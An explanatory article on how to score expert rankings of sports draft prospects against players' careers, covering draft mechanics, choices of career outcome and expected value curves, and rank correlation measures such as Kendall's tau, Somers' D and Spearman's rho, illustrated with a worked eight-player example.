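# How to measure the accuracy of expert rankings: the case of sports draft prospects

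## What is being forecast when experts rank draft prospects?

In a draft, the teams of a professional sports league take turns choosing new players. The National Football League (NFL), the National Basketball Association (NBA), the National Hockey League (NHL) and Major League Baseball (MLB), the four large North American leagues, each hold one every year. In the months beforehand, scouts, journalists and the teams' own staff rank the candidates by expected quality. Years later, these rankings can be compared with the players' careers. How to make that comparison depends on what each ranker was trying to forecast, and rankers with different aims often produce lists that look alike.

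### How a draft works

Football has the simplest draft. Each of the NFL's 32 teams gets one pick, or numbered turn, in each of seven rounds. ("Pick" also means the player chosen with that turn.) The team with the previous season's worst record chooses first in every round and the champion chooses last, which steers new talent towards weak teams. The league adds some compensatory picks in the later rounds, mainly for teams that have lost players to rivals. A player is eligible once he has been out of high school for three years and has either used up his years of college play or received the league's permission to enter early. League staff check the eligibility of about 3,000 college players a year, and the teams choose roughly 250. The draft class is everyone eligible in a given year, chosen or not.

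Drafts in the other leagues differ in length and in who is eligible. Basketball has two rounds and usually 60 picks, for a draft class of about 300 (Fisher and Montague, 2024, *Improving the Aggregation and Evaluation of NBA Mock Drafts*). Hockey has seven rounds and takes players as young as 18 (New Jersey Devils, 2026, *Devils Draft Central*). Baseball has 20 rounds and admits players straight from high school (MLB, *Rule 4 Draft*). Baseball's rules come from a labour agreement covering 2022 to 2026. They may change, because no new agreement was in place when the league locked out its players on December 2, 2026 (MLB, 2026).

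These three leagues also hold a lottery for the first picks, because a strict reverse order rewards a bad team for losing more games. In 2018 the NBA's worst team had a 25 percent chance of the first pick. From 2027 the three worst teams will each have a 5.4 percent chance and the seven teams above them 8.1 percent each, as the Associated Press reported in *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery process* (2026).

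Teams can trade their picks for other picks or for established players. *The Loser's Curse*, a study of the football draft, gives the example of a team that trades the 4th pick for the 12th and 31st (Massey and Thaler, 2013). Some teams trade away all their early-round picks. Minnesota had no pick before number 89 in the 2026 hockey draft because it had traded its first two for experienced players (NHL, 2026).

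A drafted football player can sign only with the team that drafted him. Undrafted players in both football and basketball can sign with any team that wants them. Most football teams sign several undrafted players each year, according to Massey and Thaler, so a player can go undrafted and still have a career.

### Three lists that people confuse

A big board ranks prospects by how good its author expects them to be. A mock draft forecasts the draft order, which is the order in which the teams actually choose players. Making a mock draft requires judging what 30 or so teams think of the players, and good contacts help with that. Fisher and Montague describe the better mock draft authors piecing together what they hear from agents, amateur teams and other sources, some of it unknown to the public.

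A ranking's label does not reliably show what it forecasts. FantasyPros describes its *2026 NFL Draft Big Board* (2026), which had the quarterback Fernando Mendoza first, as a compilation of mock drafts. Two days before the draft, Infante's *2026 NFL Draft Big Board* (2026) ranked Caleb Downs of Ohio State first, though he was not in FantasyPros' top six. Mendoza went first in the draft, which counts in favour of the FantasyPros list as a mock draft but has no bearing on whether Infante was right about Downs.

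In 2018 Jonathan Givony, who covered the basketball draft for the broadcaster ESPN, forecast that one player would be picked first but preferred another. His mock draft had the Phoenix Suns using the first pick on Deandre Ayton, a seven-foot center from the University of Arizona. Arizona Sports' *ESPN's Givony on Suns' choice* (2018) reported an interview in which he said he would take Luka Dončić, a Slovenian guard then playing for Real Madrid, and that he was "definitely in the minority there". Phoenix took Ayton, and Dončić went third. By late 2026 Dončić had made the All-NBA First Team, the league's selection of the season's five best players, six times, while Ayton had not played in an All-Star Game.

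Suppose one list ranks Ayton first and another ranks Dončić first. Judged against the draft order, the Ayton list gets the first pick exactly right, and the Dončić list puts Dončić two places too high. Judged against the two players' careers so far, the Dončić list is right and the Ayton list is badly wrong. Both of Givony's forecasts proved right, but anyone who scored his mock draft against careers would have penalized him for an opinion he did not hold.

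Zone Coverage's *2016 NFL Consensus Board Evaluating vs Forecasting* (2016) divided public football boards into "forecasters", which rely on inside information or openly try to predict the draft, and "evaluators", which try to judge talent. It then compared the two groups on the players they disagreed about most. For the 2014 draft, the forecasters were closer to a player's actual draft position 48 times and the evaluators 19 times, with 11 ties. For 2015, the count was 26 to 16, with 8 ties. The forecasters had no such consistent lead in predicting performance on the field. When the site ranked rookies by their playing grades and converted the ranks into points, the forecasters had the smaller average error for the 2014 class (213 points against 259) and the evaluators for the 2015 class (176 against 193). Two classes with so little professional play are too few to settle which group judges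 talent better. The two groups are also hard to separate cleanly, because inside information about an injury helps with both predicting the draft and judging talent. In 2016, the forecasters ranked the linebacker Jaylon Smith 44th and the evaluators ranked him 16th, and Zone Coverage attributed the gap to the forecasters' knowledge of his medical condition.

Still, the lists share most of their names. The football analytics company PFF compared the draft with a consensus board, a single ranking made by combining many big boards, and found that the two agreed on about 80 percent of the players at nearly every depth. Evidence about which list is better therefore has to come from the other 20 percent and from how each list orders the players they share.

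### Why draft order is an imperfect record of beliefs

Each draft pick is one team's choice among the players who are left, but most research treats the draft order as the teams' joint ranking. Massey and Thaler reason that a team that uses an early pick on a player is implicitly forecasting that he will do well. In Fisher and Montague's simple model, every team has its own ranking of all the available players and takes the highest-ranked one remaining. Outsiders could predict the draft perfectly if they could see those rankings, but they see only about two choices per team per year, far too few to reconstruct 30 private rankings. Fisher and Montague therefore assume a single league-wide order, and concede that they cannot tell how strong that assumption is.

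Their own example suggests it is fairly strong. In 2017 Boston traded the first pick to Philadelphia for the third pick and other assets. Philadelphia took Markelle Fultz, the strong favourite to go first, the Los Angeles Lakers took Lonzo Ball, and Boston took Jayson Tatum. Fisher and Montague infer that Boston had preferred Tatum all along and would probably have taken him first if it had kept its pick. If so, a mock draft with Tatum third was exactly right about him but would have been two places out without the trade, even if no team changed its mind about any player.

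Teams also pass over players they rate highly because of who is already on their roster. Givony called Ayton the safe choice partly because Phoenix needed a center. Fisher and Montague think that basketball teams usually take the most talented player regardless of position, and that fit matters more in football. Football rankings are also ambiguous because a moderately good quarterback can be worth more to a team than an excellent player at another position. PFF notes that the consensus board doesn't specially adjust for the value of quarterbacks. A team and a journalist could therefore agree about how well two prospects play and still rank them in opposite orders.

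In baseball, money also affects the order in which players are picked. The league assigns a dollar value to every pick in the first ten rounds, and a team can spend the total value of its picks on signing bonuses for them without a penalty. A team can therefore use an early pick on a player who will accept less than the assigned value, and spend the savings on a more expensive player later. Baseball America's *2023 MLB Draft* (2023) warns that "going sooner doesn't always mean a team took the best player", and re-sorts that year's first round by signing bonus to get a better idea of what teams thought of the players.

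### What an ordered list leaves out

Even a careful big board that ranks prospects only by future quality is a limited forecast, because it gives no probabilities. If one analyst thinks Dončić has a 51 percent chance of having a better career than Ayton, and another thinks the chance is 95 percent, both will rank Dončić above Ayton.

This matters because the standard tools for grading forecasts need the probabilities. The best known is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

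$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *N* is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. If Dončić does have the better career, the cautious analyst scores (0.51 − 1)² = 0.24 and the confident one (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. If he does not, they score 0.26 and 0.90. A confident forecast therefore scores better than a cautious one if it is right, but much worse if it is wrong. A bare ranking supplies no *p*, so it can't be scored this way. One could estimate the probabilities, for instance from how often past players at each rank became stars, but the score would then depend on the quality of that conversion as well as the ranking.

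A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the players are. FantasyPros publishes the average position behind each rank, and in April 2026 its third player averaged 4.0, its fourth 6.7 and its fifth 7.0. The gap between third and fourth was nine times the gap between fourth and fifth, but each counts as one place in the ranking. These averages describe where mock drafters expected players to be picked, so they are only an analogy for gaps in talent. Fisher and Montague point out that ability among the world's best players is heavily skewed, with a few far ahead of the rest, so the difference between neighbouring picks shrinks on average as the draft goes on. Swapping the first and second players is therefore usually a worse mistake than swapping the 51st and 52nd.

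Lists also don't cover every prospect. Mock drafts in Fisher and Montague's collection name anywhere from a handful of players to about 150. Infante graded more than 400 prospects but published a ranking of only 150, so readers can't tell whether an omitted player narrowly missed the list or was far from making it.

### Why sport is still a good place to test rankings

A company that rejects an applicant rarely finds out how he would have done. Massey and Thaler observe that sport is one of the few occupations, perhaps along with academia, in which employers can easily follow the candidates they did not hire. Phoenix passed on Dončić in 2018 and has been able to watch him play for other teams since. Teams can also follow some undrafted players, 46 of whom from the 2018 class have appeared in at least one NBA game, while three of the 60 drafted players never have. Football teams have been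 drafting since 1936, with a lot of money at stake and ample time to learn. They also see prospects play the same game for several years before choosing. Massey and Thaler argue that this makes the task, if anything, easier than picking a chief executive, so poor forecasting in the draft would suggest that employers elsewhere forecast poorly too.

Scoring the rankings is still difficult. The analyst has to decide which outcome stands for a good career, since games played, peak ability and value to a team can put the same players in different orders. The analyst also has to choose a statistic. The common correlations treat a mistake at the bottom of the list like a mistake at the top, which is why Fisher and Montague use rank-biased overlap, a measure of shared names that gives the top more weight. Most undrafted players never get the chance to show what they could have done, and leaving them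 out produces selection bias. The ranking may also influence the careers used to test it, if teams give more playing time and patience to the players they drafted early. And many careers are unfinished, or right-censored, at the time of the analysis. In December 2026 Dončić is 27 and Ayton 28, so even the comparison between those two is provisional.

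## Which career outcome should a ranking be scored against?

Deandre Ayton and Luka Dončić have both had long NBA careers. A test based only on whether a prospect reached the league would give the same mark to an analyst who ranked Ayton first and one who ranked Dončić first. A test based on All-Star selections would give the second analyst a much higher mark. Both tests are reasonable, but they measure different things. It is best to choose the outcome before seeing any results, because a ranking that does badly on one outcome may do well on another.

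The choice of career outcome can halve the measured accuracy of the same picks. Schuckers and Argeris (2014), in *You Can Beat the "Market"*, checked how often ice hockey teams in the 1998 to 2002 drafts took the best player still available at a position. The teams did so 20 percent of the time when players were judged by time on the ice over seven seasons, 11 percent when judged by games played, and 10 percent when judged by goals versus threshold (GVT), an estimate of how many goals a player adds compared with a freely available substitute.

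### From reaching the league to becoming a star

The simplest outcome is whether a player ever appears in the league. This distinguishes between prospects much better in hockey than in football. In football, National Football Post's *Probabilities of the NFL Draft* puts the chance of making a roster at 75 percent even for the latest picks. In hockey, Schuckers (2011) found that 91.7 percent of first-round picks played at least one NHL game, compared with 21.0 percent of seventh-round picks. But measuring only whether a player reaches the league counts a one-game career the same as a thousand-game career, so it favours rankings that put safe prospects ahead of raw ones who might become stars.

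Counts of games played or started also reflect durability and how much coaches wanted to use the player. They exist for every position and go back decades. They are a weak measure of quality once a player is good enough to keep his job, and they favour rankings full of dependable regulars. They also depend on the team. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026) notes that a young player's minutes partly reflect the opportunity his team gives him, which may depend on where it drafted him.

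Honours such as All-Star selections identify the best players and favour rankings that take risks on players with high potential. But a solid ten-year professional usually scores zero, the same as someone who never played. Scores also depend on which selections count. Football's all-star game, the Pro Bowl, replaces players who drop out, and National Football Post gives no credit to the replacements.

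Some analysts combine honours with playing time, which means choosing weights. The sports site Grantland gave 1 point per start (16 for a full season), 10 for a Pro Bowl and 20 for an All-Pro selection, which is a rarer honour. These weights are a judgment rather than something derived from the data, and different ones could change the order of the players.

### Totals, rates and replacement level

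Games and All-Star selections are totals, which grow with the length of a career, while a rate measures performance per game or per play. Rates look fairer to a good player with few opportunities, but they are unreliable in small samples. *Evaluating National Football League Draft Choices* (Boulier, Stekler and colleagues, 2009) uses the league's passer rating, which measures efficiency per pass, to study quarterbacks drafted between 1974 and 2005. Peyton Manning had the highest rating among those who threw more than 50 passes. Six quarterbacks rated higher, but five of them had thrown 30 passes or fewer, and the sixth no more than 50.

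Requiring a minimum amount of play removes these cases but creates another problem. An earlier study by Berri and Simmons looked mainly at seasons in which a quarterback had at least 100 plays, and found little relation between draft position and performance. Boulier and colleagues replied that a quarterback who gets 100 plays in a season is almost by definition a success. Only 24 percent of quarterbacks drafted in the third round or later lasted five years, and part of a team's skill is predicting who will. This reply is convincing if the aim is to score a ranking of prospects, because a filter on playing time excludes many of the ranker's worst mistakes from the score.

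Value above replacement combines the two approaches. In its basic form it is

$$\text{value} = (\text{player's rate} - \text{replacement rate}) \times \text{playing time}$$

where replacement level is the performance of a freely available substitute. Suppose one hockey player is worth 0.05 goals a game more than a substitute over 400 games, and another 0.10 goals over 100 games. The second has the better rate, but the first has added 20 goals and the second only 10. Wins above replacement (WAR) expresses the result in wins, basketball's value over replacement player (VORP) in points, and GVT in goals.

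These measures favour rankings that find players who are both good and durable, which is close to what a team wants. Two of the six charts for valuing picks in PFF's *2026 NFL Draft trade analyzer* use WAR. However, these measures require an estimate of how much each player contributed to the team's success. That is difficult in football, where 11 players act together on every play, and different models can give the same player different values.

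Grades per play rely on human judgement instead. According to Shaffer and Shaffer, who studied the 2011 to 2020 football drafts, PFF's analysts mark every player on every play from −2 to +2, where 0 is the expected execution. PFF then converts the marks to a scale from 0 to 100. Grades capture work that ordinary statistics miss, such as blocking. But they don't measure how much a player played, so scoring against them rewards rankings that find good part-time players and does little to penalise those that miss injury risks.

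### Comparing a quarterback with a guard

A quarterback throws passes and a guard blocks for him, so no ordinary statistic covers both. Boulier and colleagues therefore compare players only with others at the same position. This avoids false comparisons but discards the part of the forecast contained in a player's overall draft position. If the first two quarterbacks in one draft go first and second overall, and the first two in another go 50th and 55th, both pairs are ranked first and second among quarterbacks.

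Scoring a whole ranking requires a common scale across positions. Sometimes a rough adjustment is enough. Schuckers and Argeris credited goalies with 20 minutes of ice time per game, far less than they play, to make them comparable with skaters. *Expected value curves don't tell the full story* (2024) suggests using salary as the scale.

A drafted player's first contract is little use for scoring a ranking, because his pay depends mostly on where he was drafted. The second contract is more informative, since by then teams have watched him for several years. Massey and Thaler used veteran pay to estimate the dollar value of performance. They sorted each football player's seasons into five categories: out of the league, backup, occasional starter, regular starter and Pro Bowl player. They then estimated how pay in a player's sixth to eighth years depended on his playing position and his previous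 five seasons, giving recent seasons more weight. On average, a season was worth about $0.9 million for a backup, $1.9 million for an occasional starter, $4.8 million for a regular starter and $8.2 million for a Pro Bowl player. Quarterbacks earned over 50 percent more than players at the next best-paid position.

A salary-based outcome therefore favours rankings that put quarterbacks high. This is appropriate for judging predictions of a player's value to his team, but not predictions of how good he will be at his own position. Salaries also partly reflect draft position. Massey and Thaler found that a player's original pick still predicted his pay more than five years later, even after they accounted for performance. Either their performance categories missed some aspect of quality or teams were slow to change their minds. Comparing salaries across years also requires stating pay as a share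 of the salary cap, the league's limit on a team's total pay, because the cap rose from $34.6 million in 1994 to $128 million in 2009.

### The pile of zeros

Of the players chosen in the 1998 to 2002 hockey drafts, 54 percent never played an NHL game. Their score for games played is zero, but for a measure that can go negative, the analyst has to choose a score. Schuckers and Argeris gave these players a GVT of −30, just below the worst real total of −27.7. The average for all drafted players was then −12. With 0 in place of −30, it would have been about +4. The median was −30, the value the researchers had assigned.

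The score assigned to players who never reached the league also changes the ranking order. A quarter of drafted players had a GVT above 0.3. Since 54 percent never played, about 21 percent must have reached the league and finished at 0.3 or below, nearly half of those who played. A player who never appeared ranks below all of them if he is assigned −30, but if he is assigned 0, he ranks above everyone with a negative total, including players whom teams trusted for years.

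The score given to players who never play affects how much better early picks look than late ones. By Schuckers' figures, about 8 percent of first-round picks and 79 percent of seventh-round picks never play. Scoring those players 0 instead of −30 would raise the first-round average by 2.5 goals and the seventh-round average by about 24, shrinking the gap between the rounds by about 21 goals.

Assigning zero to a player who never reaches the league makes sense when measuring value to a team, because the team loses few goals through a player who never appears. A value at the bottom of the scale makes more sense when measuring ability, since a player who could not reach the league was probably worse than one who did. An analyst who is unsure which to use can report results for both.

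When a player has no grade for a season, the analyst must decide how to count it. Shaffer and Shaffer gave 35 to players whose drafting team had released them and 45 to those who were on a roster but hardly played. They rejected 0 because such extreme values would have dominated the averages. If a player earns a 70 in each of two seasons and is then out of the league for two, his average is 52.5 if each missing season counts as 35, 35 if it counts as 0, and 70 if the analyst ignores it. Shaffer and Shaffer did not grade players drafted in the sixth and seventh rounds, because too few of them had played enough.

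In *Model Trees for Identifying Exceptional Players in the NHL Draft*, Schulte, Liu and Li (2018) deal with the many players who have zero NHL games by predicting a simpler outcome, whether a prospect will play at least one game. They rank prospects by their estimated chance of doing so, then compare that ranking with games played over seven years, including the players with zero games. They warn against comparing their results directly with those of an earlier model, partly because it left out drafted players who never played.

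### The expected value curve

To judge whether a player did well for a 40th pick, one needs to know what 40th picks usually do. The expected value curve gives the average outcome at each pick, estimated from past drafts:

$$f(x) = E[Y \mid \text{pick} = x]$$

Here *Y* is the chosen outcome and *x* the pick number. The curve also turns a ranking into a numerical forecast. A prospect ranked fifth is forecast to produce *f*(5), and the analyst can measure how far his actual outcome was from that number.

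Averaging the players at each pick does not work well because each pick has too few players. Five drafts contain only five 40th picks. In Schuckers and Argeris's data, games played averaged 69 with a standard deviation of 124. If players at a single pick vary that much, an average of five players will typically be off by about 55 games.

Smoothing reduces the noise by using neighbouring picks to help estimate the value of each pick. One common method, LOESS, fits a simple regression to the picks around each one, with the closest counting most. Another fits a spline, a chain of short polynomial curves that join at chosen points. Schuckers and Argeris smoothed ice time and required that the value never rise from one pick to the next. With the first pick set at 1,000, the 10th is worth 546, the 30th 238, the 60th 150 and the 210th 25.

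Each such curve is fitted to one outcome. In *An Alternative to the NFL Draft Pick Value Chart*, Schuckers fitted separate curves to four football measures, including games started and Pro Bowl appearances. A curve built from draft order also reflects the teams' choices, so using it to score a journalist's big board applies a scale derived from a different ranking.

### Is the average the right target?

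Two draft picks can have the same average outcome even if one always produces an ordinary starter and the other produces a star once in five tries and nothing otherwise. NFL Football Operations' *Building an NFL Draft Value Chart* uses players' average ratings in the Madden video game in their third to fifth years, while its *Introducing the NFL Draft Tier Chart* sorts those ratings into tiers, from backups at 64 to 70 up to superstars at 93 and above.

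The difference matters for Massey and Thaler's "loser's curse", a well-known claim that football teams overvalue the earliest draft picks. The 10th pick has roughly half the trade value of the first, yet average surplus value (the worth of a player's performance minus his pay) rises through most of the first round. Under this claim, the team that finishes last and receives the first pick benefits from it only by trading it away.

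Brill and Wyner (2024), in *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*, object to using an average. A team may care most about finding a player who can greatly improve its chance of winning a championship, and several decent players may not make up for missing him. Such a team should value a pick by the probability that the player's outcome *Y* exceeds some high bar *r*.

Their model divides the players at each pick into two groups. Busts form a spike at the bottom of the scale. The rest follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, such as a share of the salary cap. For any bar above the spike, the chance of clearing it is

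$$P(Y > r \mid x) = \bigl(1 - b(x)\bigr)\,P(B_x > r)$$

where *b*(*x*) is the chance of a bust at pick *x* and *B<sub>x</sub>* is the outcome of a player who isn't one.

The chance of getting a player worth more than 20 percent of the cap can fall much faster than the average value, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an early pick has a 20 percent chance of being a bust worth nothing, and is otherwise worth 10 percent of the cap on average. A later pick has a 50 percent chance of being a bust and is otherwise worth 5 percent on average. The overall averages are 8 and 2.5 percent of the cap, so the early pick is worth about three times as much. But if the values of players who aren't busts follow a simple Beta distribution, the chance of a player worth more than 20 percent of the cap is about 11 percent for the early pick and 0.7 percent for the later one, which makes the early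 pick worth about 15 times as much by that standard.

Brill and Wyner find the same pattern in the football data and conclude that teams can be rational to give up as much as they do for early picks. The argument is strongest for quarterbacks. One threshold in their analysis is 19.7 percent of the salary cap, a share that in practice only quarterbacks earn. A team can field only one quarterback at a time, so two mediocre ones can't replace a great one. It therefore makes sense for a team that needs a quarterback to give up a lot for a better chance at a great one.

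Massey and Thaler had anticipated a version of this objection. They considered 8,526 possible trades of one first-round pick for two later picks. On average, trading down gained 5.4 starts a season and lost no Pro Bowl selections. They also doubled the assumed value of the seven or so players a year who made all three major all-star teams, and average surplus still rose through the first round. The first result is hard to dismiss if a Pro Bowl player counts as a star. The second is a weaker reply, because enough ordinary starters can make up for a missing superstar in an average.

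The disagreement therefore depends on how rare a player the team wants, and there is the least evidence about the rarest players. Few quarterbacks ever earn more than about 20 percent of the salary cap, so estimates of that chance depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Brill and Wyner show that a sensible goal could explain the trades, but not that teams have that goal. Teams also use early picks on positions where no one earns close to that much. Massey and Thaler's pay data end in 2008, and the league changed what drafted players cost when it introduced a fixed wage scale in 2011.

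### All-Star curves in four leagues

Abell, Soloway-Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *All-Star Based Evaluation of Draft Value Curves*, a study published by the Wharton School, used All-Star selections to compare the four leagues. They fitted splines to roughly 40 years of drafts, with the Pro Bowl as football's equivalent. Their equations give these values:

| League | Expected selections, 1st pick | Expected selections, 10th pick | Chance of at least one, 1st pick | Chance of at least one, 10th pick |
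|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 3.88 | 0.60 | 61% | 18% |
| NHL | 1.78 | 0.64 | 49% | 22% |
| MLB | 1.03 | 0.66 | 26% | 20% |
| NFL | 2.40 | 1.76 | 60% | 47% |

The 10th pick earns 15 percent as many all-star selections as the first pick in basketball and 73 percent as many in football, so confusing a first-pick talent with a tenth-pick talent is a much more serious mistake in basketball. The football figure also bears on the loser's curse. Teams have valued the 10th pick in trades at 50 to 60 percent of the first, a steeper drop than the one in Pro Bowl selections. Wanting Pro Bowl players would not by itself justify those valuations, so Brill and Wyner's defence works only if teams are looking for a rarer kind of star.

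In basketball, expected selections fall faster down the draft than the chance of at least one selection, because a few great players are selected year after year. These players can also distort the NBA curve, which is slightly higher at the 13th pick (0.62) than at the 10th (0.60). That bump is probably due to Karl Malone and Kobe Bryant, both 13th picks, who had 32 selections between them, so it isn't a good reason to prefer the 13th pick to the 10th.

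The comparison also depends on how Abell and colleagues line up the drafts. Basketball and hockey have the steepest declines over the first 32 picks, but baseball and hockey have the steepest when they measure position as a percentage of the whole draft. Five percent of the way through the draft is the third pick in basketball but about the 30th in baseball, where their curve runs to pick 600. They compare the curves by eye, without margins of error, and acknowledge that voting rules and roster sizes differ between leagues.

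### Matching the outcome to the question

| Outcome | Question it answers | Score for a player who never appears |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in the league | Did he make it at all? | 0 |
| Games played or started | How long and how often did teams use him? | 0 |
| All-Star or similar honours | Did he become one of the best? | 0, the same as most solid professionals |
| Value above replacement (WAR, VORP, GVT) | How much did he add beyond a freely available substitute? | 0, or a chosen value below the worst real player |
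| Grade per play | How well did he perform when he played? | None, so the analyst must assign one |
| Second contract, as a share of the salary cap | What did teams think he was worth after watching him? | 0 |
| Clearing an elite bar | Did he become the rare player who can transform a team? | 0, the same as everyone below the bar |

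## How do rank correlations score a ranking, and what do they miss?

Once an analyst has chosen an outcome, the usual way to summarize how well a ranking matches players' careers in one number is a rank correlation, which compares two orderings. It is 1 if the orderings match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Different versions can give the same ranking different scores, partly because they treat ties differently. Ties are common in a draft class because many players finish with a career value of zero.

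An invented class of eight shows how each version works. A big board ranks players A to H first to eighth, and their careers turn out like this:

| Player | Board rank | Career value | Outcome rank | Gap between ranks | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 25 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
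| G | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |

B, E and G finished level in the last three places, so each gets the average of 6, 7 and 8.

### Counting pairs

Eight players make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. A pair is in the right order if the player ranked higher on the board had the better career. A did better than six of the seven players below him, all but C. Of the six players below B, four did better than him, and E and G tied with him at zero. C did better than all five players below him, and D did better than three of four, all but F. E did worse than F and H and tied with G. F did better than both G and H, and G did worse than H. That makes 16 pairs in the right order, 9 in the wrong order and 3 tied.

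Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, proposed it as a coefficient that is easy to calculate and has a natural interpretation. With *c* for the number of right (concordant) pairs, *d* for the wrong (discordant) ones and *n* for the number of players, the original version, now called tau-a, is

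$$\tau_a = \frac{c-d}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{16-9}{28} = 0.25$$

If someone picks two of the eight players at random, there is a 57 percent chance that the board has them in the right order and a 32 percent chance that it has them in the wrong order. Tau-a is the difference, 25 percentage points. The number of wrong pairs, nine, is also the number of swaps between neighbours needed to put the board right.

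In *Parameters behind "nonparametric" statistics*, Newson (2002) gives the example of two lecturers whose marks for the same exam scripts have a tau-a of 0.7, and describes them as 70 percent more likely to agree than to disagree about which of two scripts is better. That wording understates their agreement. If no marks are tied, they agree on 85 percent of pairs and disagree on 15 percent, so agreement is almost six times as likely.

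### Four ways to treat a tie

Tau-a counts tied pairs in the denominator but not in the numerator, so ties pull it towards zero. Even a perfect board can score no more than one minus the share of tied pairs, which in this class is 25/28, or 0.89. *Swap distance minimization in SOV languages. Cognitive and mathematical foundations* (2023), a linguistics paper, has a short proof of the general limit.

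Tau-b makes a partial correction. Let *t<sub>x</sub>* be the number of pairs tied only on the board and *t<sub>y</sub>* the number tied only on the outcome. Then

$$\tau_b = \frac{c-d}{\sqrt{(c+d+t_x)(c+d+t_y)}} = \frac{7}{\sqrt{25 \times 28}} = 0.265$$

Tau-b's denominator is the geometric mean of the number of pairs that the outcome separates (25) and the number that the board separates (28). Tau-b can reach 1 if both lists tie exactly the same players, but a board without ties cannot reach 1 when the outcome has them. The best possible score here is 0.94. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) describes tau-b as reducing the problem but not solving it. Tau-b is also hard to explain in words, as *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) points out, although much statistical software reports it.

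Gamma leaves out every tied pair:

$$\gamma = \frac{c-d}{c+d} = \frac{7}{25} = 0.28$$

Goodman and Kruskal (1954), in *Measures of Association for Cross Classifications*, defined gamma as the probability that a pair is in the right order minus the probability that it is in the wrong order, given that the pair is not tied. Their example had far more ties than the invented class. They compared wives' education with how effectively couples planned their families, using 1,438 couples in Indianapolis. For two couples picked at random, the chance of the same order on both scales was 0.301, the chance of opposite orders was 0.163, and the chance of a tie was 0.536. Gamma was 0.298. Counting the ties in the denominator, as tau-a does, would have given 0.138, so more than half of the relationship's apparent strength comes from excluding ties.

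Somers' D leaves out only the pairs that are tied on one chosen list. For scoring a board, that list should be the outcome:

$$D = \frac{c-d}{c+d+t_x} = \frac{7}{25} = 0.28$$

The score depends on which list's ties are left out. Leaving out pairs tied on the board instead would give 7/28, or 0.25, because this board has no ties and all 28 pairs would count. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021) uses Somers' D in the same direction to score rankings of scientists against the awards they won.

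Concordance is the same information on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the proportion of comparable pairs in the right order, with half credit for any pair that the board leaves tied:

$$C = \frac{c + t_x/2}{c+d+t_x} = \frac{D+1}{2} = \frac{16}{25} = 0.64$$

Therneau and Atkinson (2024), in *Concordance*, explain concordance as an experiment. A forecaster sees two subjects at a time and picks the one that will do better, and the score is the share of correct picks. A forecaster who can't decide flips a coin, which is why a tie gets half credit. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. Therneau and Atkinson consider 0.50 to 0.55 unimpressive, because someone who knows almost nothing about the topic could reach it by getting the obvious pairs right and guessing the rest.

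### Spearman's rho

Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on ranks. With *x* for a player's board rank and *y* for his outcome rank,

$$\rho = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{15}{\sqrt{42 \times 40}} = 0.366$$

Both sets of ranks average 4.5. The squared differences from that average add up to 42 for the board ranks and 40 for the outcome ranks, because three of the outcome ranks are tied.

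Textbooks often give a shortcut based on the squared gaps between ranks, which add up to 52 here:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 52}{8 \times 63} = 0.381$$

In this formula *d<sub>i</sub>* is a player's gap, not the number of wrong pairs. The shortcut is exact only when there are no ties. The error is small in this class but grows quickly with the number of players tied at zero. Among seventh-round hockey picks, about 79 percent of whom never play in the NHL, the shortcut would give a random ordering a score of about 0.25 instead of about zero. Schulte and colleagues computed rho both ways for their hockey data, where the only ties were among players with no NHL games. Their model's ranking beat the draft order under both formulas, so the choice of formula did not affect their conclusion.

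Rho cannot be read as the probability of ordering a pair correctly. It also penalizes large misses heavily because it squares them. B's fall from second to last accounts for 25 of the 52 points of squared error. Rho became popular partly because it was much easier than tau to calculate by hand. Hauke and Kossowski report in *Comparison of Values of Pearson's and Spearman's Correlation Coefficients* that Kendall thought tau preferable from most theoretical points of view.

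### Which version suits a draft

The scores for the eight players run from 0.25 to 0.64, though nothing about the board or the careers has changed. Part of the spread comes from the scale, since 0.64 on concordance and 0.28 on Somers' D are the same result. The rest comes from ties and from rho's different arithmetic. The effect of ties is easiest to see by asking what a perfect board would score, first in this class and then in one where 54 percent of players finish with zero, as in the 1998 to 2002 hockey drafts:

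| Measure | The example board | Perfect board, same eight careers | Perfect board, 54% of players at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Tau-b | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.366 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Gamma | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |
| Somers' D | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |
| Concordance | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |

The last column assumes a large draft class in which no two players who reached the league tie. A tau-a of 0.35 would then be about half the maximum possible in hockey, but only about a third of the maximum in a sport with no ties. Comparing the two sports on tau-a would therefore make the hockey scouts look worse than they are. *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (2025) recommends calculating the attainable range before judging the strength of a relationship.

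Somers' D or concordance is the best choice when the board has no ties but the outcome has many. Two players who both finished with zero were probably not equally good, but the outcome doesn't show which was better, so, as Therneau and Atkinson argue, the pair cannot help to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Concordance is easier to explain, and it extends to unfinished careers by leaving out pairs whose order is not yet known. Tau-b makes more sense for comparing two lists of equal standing, such as two analysts' boards that both put players in tiers.

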